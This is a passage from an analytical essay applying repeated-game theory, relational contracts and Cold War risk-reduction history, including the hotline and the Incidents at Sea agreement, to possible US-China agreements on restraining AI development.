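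Losses of this kind would almost disappear if the evidence showed who had cheated. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives each at least what it could secure alone. Their central condition is that violations by different players must produce different patterns of public evidence. A single alarm that sounds whichever government cheats fails this condition, so any punishment has to hurt both governments.

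Wolitzky showed that compensation can deter cheating when each side has its own alarm. Suppose the probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.5, and a government whose alarm sounds must give the other something worth 2.5. Cheating raises the chance of owing compensation by 40 percentage points, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which cancels the gain. The compensation evens out over time, so each side averages the full 2. A government that refuses to compensate the other faces a permanent race, which is far worse for it. Wolitzky's players pay in money, but governments might instead accept a lower limit on computing power for the next year, or extra inspections. They would first have to agree whose alarm had sounded, which is hard when a company or a military unit may have acted without permission.

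### When each government has its own evidence

Washington and Beijing would each have their own satellites, intercepts and informants, and would see little of what the other had learned. Suppose each side's intelligence service raises a false alarm in 10% of rounds, independently of the other's. Both services would then raise one in 1% of rounds, and exactly one would in 18%. So in nearly every round with a false alarm, only one government would have a reason to punish. The other would see only that its rival had stopped cooperating, and might take this for unprovoked cheating.

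Suppose that the United States expects China to comply and then sees a suspicious sign. If it really believes that China complies, it must attribute the sign to error, so it has no reason to begin a costly punishment. If China can predict this, it can cheat without fear of punishment. In *Lecture 8*, Wolitzky (2024) sets out the proof for a simple two-round game whose first round has the payoffs of the standard example. If the two sides' errors are independent, and each side follows a fixed plan that it strictly prefers to any other, both cheat in the first round, even if errors are extremely rare.

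Economists have found ways around this result. Cooperation can survive if the two sides' evidence is so closely linked that each can guess what the other has seen, or if each side sometimes cheats at random. With random cheating, a suspicious sign is informative again because the rival may really have cheated, so a threat to punish becomes believable. Expecting some cheating can therefore help support cooperation, which suits rivals who already expect it. Wolitzky warned that such arrangements are delicate and hard to extend to other games.

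Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributed the difficulty to players' lack of shared information, and reported that researchers had recently shown that cooperation is possible in some of these games. The results still depend on what is required of a strategy. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) covers strategies that remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors, a sensible requirement if nobody knows exactly how patient a government is. Under this requirement, players of the prisoner's dilemma cheat in every round when errors are independent.

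### Why consultation helps

If private evidence is the problem, the two sides can try to make it public. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) studies firms that can see their own sales but not their rivals' prices. After a month of weak sales, one firm may suspect secret price cuts while another, whose sales held up, suspects nothing. The paper constructs arrangements in which the firms voluntarily tell each other what they have observed, and proves that patient firms can then cooperate much as they could with public information.

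This gives two governments a reason beyond goodwill to consult each other. If a government presents its evidence before it retaliates, the accused knows what the punishment is for and when it will end. Both can then race and return to restraint at the same time, as the two-round scheme requires. The accused can also point out an innocent cause, which would reduce false alarms. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 could serve this purpose if they also used it for complaints about each other's conduct.

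But a government may prefer to keep quiet. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, pointed out that a player who reports suspicious evidence may set off a sanction that hurts it as well. A government that values the agreement therefore has a reason to hide what it has seen, and it may also want to protect its spies. Compte found that this problem is easier to solve with three or more players, because cheating may then come to light even if some say nothing. For two players, he proved only the weaker result that they can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

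Compte also found that players can do better by disclosing their observations late. Delay lets them judge several observations together instead of one at a time, and a would-be cheater does not know how much evidence has already built up against it. Suppose governments review the record every ten rounds and punish only if the alarm has sounded at least four times. A side that always complied would be punished in about 1.3% of reviews, and one that cheated every round in about 83%. The chance of at least one false alarm over the same ten rounds is 65%, so governments that respond to each alarm would punish the innocent far more often.

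With AI, waiting to review evidence of cheating may leave too little time to respond. If a round lasts a year, a review every ten rounds could come years after a six-month secret training run has ended. Governments could save evidence on slow-moving matters, such as the number of chips in declared data centres, for periodic reviews, and consult at once about anything that might be a breakout.

### From cartels to arms races

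Arms races raise the same problems, but the rivals in them also make mistakes that the cartel models leave out. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) examined whether states could slow an arms race by acting alone, by bargaining through their actions, or by negotiating. They drew examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that had not ended in war. They distinguished four sources of uncertainty: a rival may misrepresent its aims, intelligence may be poor, officials may misread what they see, and leaders may lose control of their own organisations. An unreliable alarm represents only poor intelligence. Downs and colleagues noted that imperfect information can lead states into an arms race even when their preferences otherwise would not.

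George Downs and David Rocke took the argument further in an article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, and then in a 1990 book. They used "tacit bargaining" to mean that a state tries to influence another mainly through its actions rather than through diplomacy. For example, a state at war may hold back its chemical weapons in the hope that its enemy will do the same. The article quotes a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin, under which the United States would build 400 small missiles but temporarily withdraw half its nuclear forces. It would send half its submarines to the Antarctic, put half its bombers into storage and pile 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman silos. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the United States would make the arrangement permanent.

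Downs and Rocke simulated a state that does not know what kind of rival it faces. The rival might match each change in the state's arms, keep building regardless, or reciprocate cautiously, answering a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. They compared seven strategies against these rivals and found which did best given how likely the state thought each kind of rival was. A government deciding whether to begin with restraint on AI has the same kind of choice. The better strategy depends on its estimate of the rival, and the different kinds may look much the same at first.

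They also gave the states a bias in how they perceived each other's moves. A larger bias, they wrote, "makes tacit bargaining almost impossible", while a smaller one would have been "historically naive". To illustrate the first problem with invented numbers, suppose states A and B each add 10 weapons a year, and then A adds only 4. If B reciprocates cautiously, it will split the difference and add 7. But if each side overestimates the other's increase by 3, B sees 7 instead of 4 and adds 8.5. A then sees 11.5, more than the 10 A originally added, and concludes that its gesture has failed, although both sides have slowed down.

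This is a more serious problem than the errors in Green and Porter's model, where firms know how often prices fall by chance and set the trigger to allow for it. Two biased governments would each believe that their own trigger was well set and that the rival's complaints were dishonest. Consultation might correct the bias if they compared actual figures, but Downs and Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* is about states that often had to rely on actions alone. It therefore supports a narrower hope than the cartel models do. Restraint is possible without full verification, but governments that badly misjudge each other may not recognise the other's restraint.

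### Where an AI rivalry may differ

Green and Porter assumed a stable industry, in which firms face the same choice in every period and know what to expect of each other. In AI, the gain from cheating may grow with each generation of models, so a punishment that deters today may be too weak in two years. Two rounds of racing may also have lasting effects, because governments will keep what their laboratories discover, whereas a firm that floods the market for ten weeks can cut output again. If one side pulls ahead during the race, it may have no reason to return to the old limit.

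Deterrence also requires governments to care enough about later rounds. In the standard example, δ, the weight a government gives the next round relative to the current one, must be at least 1/3 when cheating is always visible. It must be at least about 0.59 when an alarm detects cheating 50% of the time and goes off falsely 10% of the time, and about 0.91 when the detection rate falls to 20%. A leader facing an election may not value later rounds enough to meet the two higher thresholds.

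Faster responses would help up to a point. Downs and colleagues remarked that if a state can answer its rival's move within a week, one should model the contest as a game played every week. A cheater then gains less before the other side reacts, and δ between rounds is closer to 1. But a week also yields less evidence than a year. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit on how large a temptation any such agreement can withstand, whether the evidence is public or private:

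gain from cheating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs).

Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probability of each possible sign, and the variance measures how much payoffs differ from round to round while the agreement operates. Detectability is 0.4²/0.1 + 0.4²/0.9, or about 1.78, for the 50% alarm. It is 0.11 for the 20% alarm, which lowers the limit to a quarter of its value for the 50% alarm if nothing else changes.

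The kind of evidence also matters when governments respond very quickly. Wolitzky's lectures compare rare, damning discoveries with a reading that fluctuates constantly. If both sides always switch together between restraint and racing, discoveries can support cooperation however short the rounds are, provided that cheating makes them sufficiently more frequent, but fluctuating readings can't support it in very short rounds because the noise hides any effect of cheating. A defector's report or a photograph of a hidden data centre resembles a discovery, while electricity use is closer to a fluctuating reading, so inspectors would have to average it over months before it could deter anyone.

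Deterrence also requires both sides to expect the contest to last long enough for cheating to be punished. Suppose each round has a 20% chance of being the last, because a new technology or a new government may end the contest. The effective discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.72, and the race after an alarm must last three rounds instead of two. If the chance is above about 35% a round, governments would expect fewer than three rounds on average, counting the present one, and no punishment would be long enough. Some people in the AI industry believe the contest is about that short. A violation that ended the contest would be even harder to deter, since the cheater would never face the punishment.

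A government might also fear carrying out the punishment as much as it fears the violation. If the two sides are in a game of chicken, where an open race is the worst outcome for both, neither may believe the other's threat to race after every alarm. Downs and colleagues thought chicken too unstable to describe a long arms race. But governments that take the risk of catastrophe seriously would need a punishment milder than an open race, such as suspending a trade concession or tightening export controls, that still made the violator lose more than it gained by cheating.

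## The case for starting small and leaving room to adjust

Companies often break promises to each other and go on trading. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, reported on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers, nearly all from companies with plants in Wisconsin. He asked ten purchasing agents about cancelling orders, and all ten expected to be free to cancel if they paid the seller's main costs, such as scrapped steel. Legally, cancelling was a breach of contract, and the seller could also claim its lost profit. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept cancellations.

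Many of these companies had no settled contract to break. Buyer and seller each sent a form with its own conditions printed on the back. These conditions often conflicted, and hardly anyone read them. A packaging manufacturer checked orders from four years and found that in 60% to 75% of them, the two sides had not agreed on terms or had not formed a contract at all. They did business anyway because each wanted future orders and a good reputation in their industry.

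Economists use the term "relational contract" for an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value the continuing relationship, with no court to enforce it. Such agreements can survive a breach, which makes them attractive to people who expect some cheating between governments. On this view, Washington and Beijing should begin with a promise limited in scope, stakes or duration, so that a breach would do the other side little harm. If it goes well, they can extend it.

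### What holds an informal agreement together

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, modelled a customer who promises a supplier a bonus for good work. Both can see how good the work is, but neither could prove it in court, so the customer could take the goods and refuse to pay. After a breach, the two never rely on each other's promises again. The agreement holds if

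gain from breaking the promise ≤ (1/r) × (value of the relationship per round − value of the best fallback per round).

Here r is the interest rate, and 1/r equals δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 when δ = 0.9. In the standard example, the fallback is an open race worth 0, so a government that cheats gains 1 and loses 9 × 2 = 18.

The loss from cheating depends on how much better the relationship is than the fallback, so anything that improves the fallback weakens the agreement. Suppose again that cheating while the other side complies yields 10, a gain of 8 over compliance. The loss of 18 is enough to deter it. But if each government builds up its own chip factories and cyber defences until an open race is worth 1.2 a round, a cheater loses only 9 × 0.8 = 7.2. That is less than the gain of 8, so the agreement fails, even though both governments would still prefer restraint, which is worth 2. Baker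 and colleagues proved a similar result for firms, showing that a mediocre market can rule out a better long-term arrangement by offering too good a fallback.

The same factories and defences also protect a government whose rival cheats, so a government that prepares for a breach may make one more likely. Better detection avoids this problem because it makes cheating less rewarding without making the race easier to endure.

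A government may also lie about how well it would do without a deal. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies an employer who alone knows how good her alternatives are. It shows that if she has the bargaining power, she wants to understate them to make her promised bonus believable, and then not pay it. A government that secretly expects to win an open race has the same reason to pretend it needs the deal.

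The reason to start small is that neither government knows what kind of rival it faces. If both knew that cooperation would benefit them both, they could cooperate fully from the first day. Levin (2003) showed in *Relational Incentive Contracts* that the best relational contract can often keep the same simple terms in every round.

### Testing a rival at low stakes

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other and decide together how much to put at stake over time. In a research grant summary, Watson applied the idea to treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals. A huge agreement made quickly would be disastrous for a country that carried it out while the other cheated, so countries usually proceed in phases. A government that would not benefit from lasting cooperation may then cheat early, while little is at stake.

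Suppose that a rival is trustworthy with probability 0.6. Lasting cooperation with a trustworthy rival is worth 20, as in the standard example, but being cheated at full stakes now costs 40 instead of 1. Full cooperation at once is worth

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4,

so a government should refuse it. If the first round is at one-tenth stakes, a trustworthy rival brings 0.2 in that round and full cooperation from the next, worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 today. An untrustworthy one cheats at once and costs 4, after which the government stops cooperating. The plan is worth

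0.6 × 18.2 − 0.4 × 4 ≈ 9.3.

Full cooperation at once is worth trying only if there is at least a 67% chance that the rival is trustworthy. The small first round lowers that threshold to 18%.

A small first step can also test whether a partner is able to keep its word. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, studied firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to learn whether it can handle a large project. Similarly, a government can't be sure that a rival government controls its own AI companies. A modest promise, such as reporting serious incidents at private laboratories, would provide some evidence of whether it does.

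### A cheat that waits

An untrustworthy rival may not cheat at the first chance, as the example assumed it would. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, explained that if the stakes will rise quickly, an untrustworthy partner prefers to behave well until they are high. The government therefore can't rely on a trivial promise to expose a cheat, which would otherwise be a reason to make the first round as small as possible.

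Suppose such a rival gains 40 by cheating at full stakes and 4 at one-tenth stakes. If it keeps its word in the first round, it gets 0.2 and can then take 40 in the second, worth 36 today, so it waits until the second round to cheat. Both kinds of rival therefore pass the test, and the government moves to full stakes with the same doubts as before. The plan is then worth 0.2 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.4.

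The government can make waiting to cheat unattractive by raising the stakes slowly. Suppose the stakes rise by 5% a round and a rival could take 40 by cheating now. If it cooperates for one more round and then cheats, it gets 2 from cooperating and 42 from cheating. The 42 is worth 37.8 today, which brings the total to 39.8, so the rival does better to cheat immediately. But the stakes then take 48 rounds to climb from a tenth to the full amount, and the plan is worth only about 0.5. Starting at a third of full stakes raises the plan's value to about 1.0, because a trustworthy partner gives up less in the meantime, but the climb still takes 23 rounds.

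Both governments would find such a schedule hard to keep. Once a rival has passed the first test, it looks trustworthy, and both sides would gain by jumping to full cooperation. A cheat that foresees the jump will make sure to pass. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the partners can bind themselves to a schedule. *Starting Small and Commitment*, a companion paper by Watson, finds that when they can, the best arrangements lead trustworthy and untrustworthy partners to reveal themselves quickly, unlike when they can renegotiate. In his models, trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first, but they may gain little or take a long time to reach full cooperation.

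This is a serious weakness for AI, because if a round lasts a year, the contest may be over before even 23 rounds have passed. Shorter rounds would not help much. A rival loses little by waiting another month, so the stakes would have to rise by less each time. Starting small therefore works best against a rival that is impatient or badly disciplined, and gives much less protection against one preparing a single large violation.

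Experiments suggest that people can learn to start small on their own. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, had pairs of strangers play the prisoner's dilemma twice and choose how to divide a fixed total stake between the two rounds. Pairs earned most when they kept a little over 60% for the second round, and players moved towards that division with experience. Pairs who chose this division also earned more than pairs on whom the experimenters imposed it.

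In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) looked for drawbacks to building trust gradually. In each round of their basic game, a sender earned 24 by withholding trust. Full trust earned the sender 56 if the other player honoured it and nothing otherwise, while a low level of trust earned 32 if honoured and 20 if not. In a second version, senders could choose only full trust or none. Having the low level available raised the two players' joint earnings in just one of four comparisons, where some partners always defaulted and trust paid the sender relatively little. In the other three, most senders without that option chose full trust, and the pairs earned at least as much as those who had it. Relations between Washington and Beijing look more like the one case where small steps helped, since distrust is high and a betrayal could be damaging.

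### Terms that bend

A government can also limit its exposure by making a promise for only a set period. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of international agreements and found that the typical one has a fixed term. Over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental agreements had one. This is surprising if governments make promises credible by tying their own hands. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, which also used a random sample of agreements, found that fixed terms are more common when the future is more uncertain and governments are more averse to risk.

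The 1962 International Coffee Agreement is an example. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African countries with growing harvests wanted room to expand. They could all sign because the quotas would come up for renegotiation. Governments negotiating a cap on computing power would face the same difficulty, since nobody knows whom a cap will favour in three years. But *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, an earlier article by Koremenos, adds that renegotiation is less useful when outcomes vary a lot by chance, because the parties then learn little from experience about who is gaining.

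An expiry date also creates a last round, when neither side has any future cooperation to lose. If both sides know that the agreement will end then, both will cheat in that round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start. The agreement can hold only if they expect to renew it. The required chance of renewal is the same as the required chance of another round in a contest that might end after any round. With yearly renewal and the earlier alarm, each side must therefore believe that renewal is at least about 65% likely.

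Escape clauses let a government suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The optimal design of international trade institutions*, modelled governments that sometimes come under sudden pressure at home to raise trade barriers. With an escape clause, they can raise barriers temporarily if they accept a penalty fixed in advance, and then return to compliance. Rosendorff and Milner found that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable.

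The penalty for using an escape clause has to be high enough to discourage casual use and low enough that a government in real trouble will accept it. Suppose that cheating usually gains a government 1, but that in a rare emergency it gains 20. Without an escape clause, the government cheats in the emergency, because 20 is more than the 18 it loses when the agreement collapses. With a clause that carries a penalty of 5, it gains 15 and keeps the agreement, compared with a net gain of 2 from cheating. In an ordinary round, using the clause would lose it 4, so it complies. The penalty also covers the other side's loss, which is 3 when it gets −1 instead of 2. In an AI agreement, a government might have to announce the suspension beforehand and accept a lower cap or extra inspections the following year.

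Informal agreements are the easiest to adjust. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that governments choose them because they can conclude them quickly, keep them out of public view, avoid ratification and change them later. Avoiding ratification spares an American president a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But informal agreements are less credible, since a government damages its reputation less by dropping an understanding than by breaking a treaty.

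Some of the businessmen Macaulay interviewed also thought that a very detailed contract made partners do only what its wording required. But they could leave much unwritten because most products were standardised and a buyer could test whether it had got what it ordered. An attorney and an auditor told him that most contract disputes came from ambiguous specifications. A pledge to keep humans in control of military AI consists entirely of specifications, and nobody has agreed on how to test whether they are met.

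### Small concessions without an agreement

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to start small without a prior agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he advised the United States to announce a modest concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the Soviet Union to respond with one of its own choosing. The United States should keep taking small steps for a while even if the Soviets did nothing, and take larger risks only as they reciprocated. It would keep its nuclear deterrent throughout and resist any attempt to exploit its restraint. Osgood called this "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", or GRIT.

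The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) that events in 1963 came close to a test of this approach. On 10 June, John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. The Soviet press printed his speech in full, and Khrushchev said he was halting production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline ten days after the speech, signed the partial test ban in August and arranged a sale of American wheat in the autumn.

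Etzioni acknowledged that the first concessions gave up little. The United States had recently finished a large series of tests, and the Soviet bombers were close to obsolete. Such small concessions are poor evidence of good intentions, because a government planning to cheat later would make them too. They may still have helped by showing each government that the other would respond. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, which had frightened both leaders, or from that of Khrushchev's quarrel with China. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev used a similar method on a larger scale in 1991, when each announced withdrawals of nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty.

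### Where rival governments differ from firms

The comparison with firms is weakest on how much damage a default can do. Macaulay observed that defaults were rarely disastrous for the businesses he studied, because they could insure against them or buy from several suppliers. No government can insure against a rival gaining a decisive lead in AI.

Firms can also pay each other, and much of the theory depends on such payments. Baker and colleagues could add the two sides' temptations together because a payment can shift benefits to whichever side is more tempted. Suppose that A would gain 20 by cheating and B would gain 1, while each would lose 9 × 2 = 18 if the agreement collapsed. A would cheat. But if B paid A 0.5 a round, A would lose 9 × 2.5 = 22.5 by cheating, so it would comply, and B would still be better off than in a race. Rival governments rarely pay each other in cash. Washington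 could offer access to advanced chips instead, but that might strengthen China in the contest the agreement was meant to restrain.

The people who make the promises also change, whereas Macaulay's salesmen and purchasing agents had sometimes dealt with each other for 25 years. In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt studied agreements negotiated by a government that may lose the next election, and gave the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as recent examples that successors might not honour. An informal understanding between two presidents is especially vulnerable to a change of leader, because a successor can drop it without any legal step.

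A supplier seldom wants its customer to go bankrupt, but a government may welcome its rival's losses. Suppose that each government subtracts some fraction w of the other's payoff from its own. At w = 1, mutual restraint is worth 2 − 2 = 0, the same as an open race, so neither government gains from an agreement. Cooperation fails well before that point, because hostility raises the payoff from cheating alone to 3 + w and lowers the payoff from restraint, which cheating puts at risk, to 2(1 − w). When cheating is always visible, restraint can hold up to w = 0.81. With the alarm that misses half of all violations and sounds falsely in 10% of rounds, it can hold only up to w = 0.41, even if the punishment is permanent.

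## The case for agreeing only on what neither side gains by breaking

Governments too hostile to agree on arms limits usually still want to avoid collisions between their warships. Some people conclude that rivals should make only promises that neither would gain by breaking. Such promises need little verification, because a government that broke one would mostly hurt itself.

Most agreements that neither side gains by breaking are risk-reduction agreements, which aim to prevent accidents and misreadings but don't limit arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union signed at least six between 1963 and 1989, including one that set up a hotline and one that set rules for ships that meet at sea.

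### A rule that both sides want to follow

Suppose two warships approach each other head-on. If both turn to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass safely. If one turns right and the other left, they collide.

| | B turns right | B turns left |
|---|---|---|
| A turns right | 2, 2 | −10, −10 |
| A turns left | −10, −10 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a coordination problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side did better by cheating whatever the other did. Here, if B turns right, A loses 12 by turning left. The difficulty is knowing what B will do, and a rule that everyone turns right removes it. A should follow the rule if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B will. A needs no inspectors and does not have to care about the future, so δ does not affect the calculation.

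Hostility also weakens this kind of agreement less. If each government subtracts a fraction w of the other's payoff from its own, a safe pass is worth 2(1 − w) and a collision −10(1 − w). Both sides therefore prefer to pass safely at any w below 1, whereas a limit that relied on the unreliable alarm failed once w exceeded 0.41. But if a collision would hurt one side much less than the other, that side can refuse to give way, and the encounter becomes a game of chicken.

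Most real agreements also require some restraint. A mock attack on an aircraft carrier gives a bomber crew practice and unsettles the enemy, so each navy might like to be the only one running them. This is a small prisoner's dilemma, but the victim sees the breach immediately and can respond in kind. If every breach is visible and the other side responds by dropping its own restraint for one round, the offender in the standard example gains 1 but loses 2 in the next round, worth 1.8 today. That loss is enough to deter the breach, and both sides can return to restraint after the round of retaliation. Such a promise is a bounded commitment, limited enough that a breach does the other side little harm.

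### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev broadcast a reply to Kennedy on Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow (Simon and Simon, 2020, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*). The Soviet Union had earlier proposed better communication between leaders, but only as part of a larger programme. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the United States said in a December 1962 paper that governments could adopt such measures separately from a larger programme. The two sides signed the hotline agreement six months later.

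Washington and Moscow chose a teletype, which prints written messages, for their hotline because a telephone call might lead to hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslations, according to Simon and Simon (2017) in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. They count 11 known episodes in which leaders used the line during the Cold War, starting in 1967, but the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* dates the first use to 1963, after Kennedy's assassination. The hotline agreement did not oblige either government to send anything, or to tell the truth when it did.

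Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages during the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel defeated Moscow's Arab allies. Egypt and the Soviet press accused the United States of joining in the fighting. Johnson denied it and suggested that Kosygin check, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that no American planes had taken part, and Soviet media dropped the accusation. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, Johnson explained that he was sending forces to the scene only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt.

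On 10 June, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless the United States made Israel stop fighting. Johnson replied without a counter-threat, and the fighting soon ended. Simon and Simon argue that Moscow may have drafted its first message before the war began, to gain time for its allies. They also point out a drawback of the line's speed. On the day of the threat, a KGB officer was due to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders exchanged their messages before Moscow could learn anything from the meeting.

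During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev exchanged 30 messages, eight of them over the hotline. Ordinary diplomatic channels had become faster. On 24 October, Brezhnev warned through those channels that the Soviet Union might send troops to enforce a ceasefire, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces. Brezhnev used the hotline two days later. Nixon replied twice on 27 October, and his second reply reported that supplies had reached a trapped Egyptian army and that the fighting was almost over.

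Simon and Simon argue that enemies would believe a hotline message they might dismiss from an ambassador because the line is a symbol. Leaders who use it in a crisis act for a while as if they trusted each other, and expect the same in return. But Moscow could check what Johnson said about the American carriers, which is a simpler explanation for that exchange. The two cases also cannot show how often a hotline helps, because Simon and Simon deliberately chose crises that ended well. They acknowledge that deterrence and pressure on allies helped to end both.

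### Notices of accidents and missile tests

The hotline left leaders to decide what to report. In the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each government promised to tell the other immediately about certain dangerous events, such as an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, or unidentified objects on its warning systems. Each also promised to give notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. Finally, each promised to maintain whatever safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use it "considers necessary", according to a summary by PNND, a network of legislators working for nuclear disarmament. Since each judged its own safeguards, neither could prove that the other had broken this last promise. The agreement named no penalties. The governments would use the hotline for urgent questions, according to the Federation of American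 Scientists, and consult on the rest.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987, gave such notices a permanent office in each capital. The idea came from Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had proposed "crisis control centers" in 1982. The centres carry routine notices, including those that arms treaties require, so staff on both sides use the link constantly, not only in emergencies. The State Department's history, *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*, records that when American forces went on high alert on 11 September 2001, the American centre told its Russian counterpart that the alert was not directed at Russia. A government could send a false message of this kind, but the recipient would still have its own satellites and radars to check it against.

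The same reasoning applies to the 1988 agreement on missile launches. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range missile from land or a submarine, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. A government gains little by staying silent, because the other side will probably detect the launch with its sensors anyway and may mistake it for an attack. A false notice would also provide little cover for a real attack, since the same sensors would show missiles leaving from other places or flying towards other targets.

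Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) calls this agreement a model of how technical risk reduction can survive extreme political tension. It also reports that the two governments tried to go further, with a joint centre for exchanging launch data and a more intrusive system of notices before and after each launch, but both plans failed because of distrust and disputes over missile defence.

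### Rules for warships

The Incidents at Sea agreement required the most of commanders. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, aircraft flew low over ships, and both sides carried out mock attacks. Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that a Soviet bomber making repeated passes near the American carrier Essex in May 1968 crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The United States had proposed talks a few weeks before the crash. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two sides signed the agreement in May 1972.

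The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required ships to keep well clear of each other, stay out of the way of the other side's formations, and not hinder carriers launching or recovering aircraft. Ships that followed the other fleet to spy on it had to keep a safe distance. The agreement banned mock attacks, aerobatics over ships, dropping dangerous objects near them and shining lights on their bridges. The navies also adopted flag signals so that a captain could tell what a foreign ship was about to do, and they normally gave three to five days' notice of any activity that might endanger ships or aircraft. Unlike the signals and notices, which solved coordination problems, the bans required restraint.

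Neither side needed inspectors, because a ship's crew could see and photograph a bomber flying over them. The offended navy complained through the naval attaché, the officer who represents a navy in a foreign capital. Admirals from both sides met in private once a year to review the complaints.

Vice Admiral Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in 1973, told his team to be completely honest and to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets". *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that the meeting began after an airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. Weinel falsely told Admiral Alekseyev, for no reason he could later explain, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev went around Washington praising Weinel's honesty. The review led to a protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to merchant ships. The reviews avoided the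 problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections, because neither navy had to reveal anything about its weapons.

### What the negotiators left out

American and Soviet naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement in only two nine-day sessions, partly because they left out several difficult matters. At American insistence, it contained no rules for encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Submarines rely on staying hidden, so a duty to signal or keep their distance could have revealed their positions.

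The Soviet Union wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The United States preferred general rules of conduct, and Moscow gave way on the understanding that they could return to the question, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. In 2016, a Russian admiral was still complaining about the lack of fixed distances. General rules were easier to agree on but are harder to enforce. A radar record can settle whether an aircraft broke a 500-metre limit, but a pilot required to use "caution" can argue that he did.

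The agreement also covered only the high seas. In 1988, two American warships asserted a right of passage by sailing through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, and Soviet warships rammed both. The governments disagreed about who had the right to be there, and better signals could not settle that. They later agreed on a common interpretation of the rules on passage.

In 1989, the two governments extended the approach to land and air forces with an agreement on dangerous military activities. It covered troops or aircraft that strayed into the other side's territory, lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, interference with command networks, and areas where both sides had agreed to take special care. Commanders were to contact each other to stop an incident, and a joint military commission would review it later. Some breaches would be easy to see, such as a patrol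 crossing a border, but jamming a command network can look like an equipment fault. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime* examines both agreements and judges the earlier one largely successful after more than four decades, despite some deficiencies.

### Did the rules make the sea safer?

In the best available count, incidents fell from 100 a year before the agreement to 40 two years after it came into force. Pedrozo, who took these figures from a 2009 article by a retired admiral, did not say what counted as an incident. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An Air University review of Winkler's book says that they also became less severe.

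The agreement may not explain the whole fall in incidents. The navies had often met because of the Vietnam War, which American forces left in 1973. If the two fleets then came close to each other half as often, incidents would have fallen from 100 to 50 without any agreement, and the agreement would explain only the remaining fall of ten. Clashes in the air had already become less common without an agreement. More than 100 American and Soviet airmen died in such clashes between 1945 and 1960, many of them on spy flights, but the clashes became much rarer once American satellites could do the spying, according to Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII* (2018).

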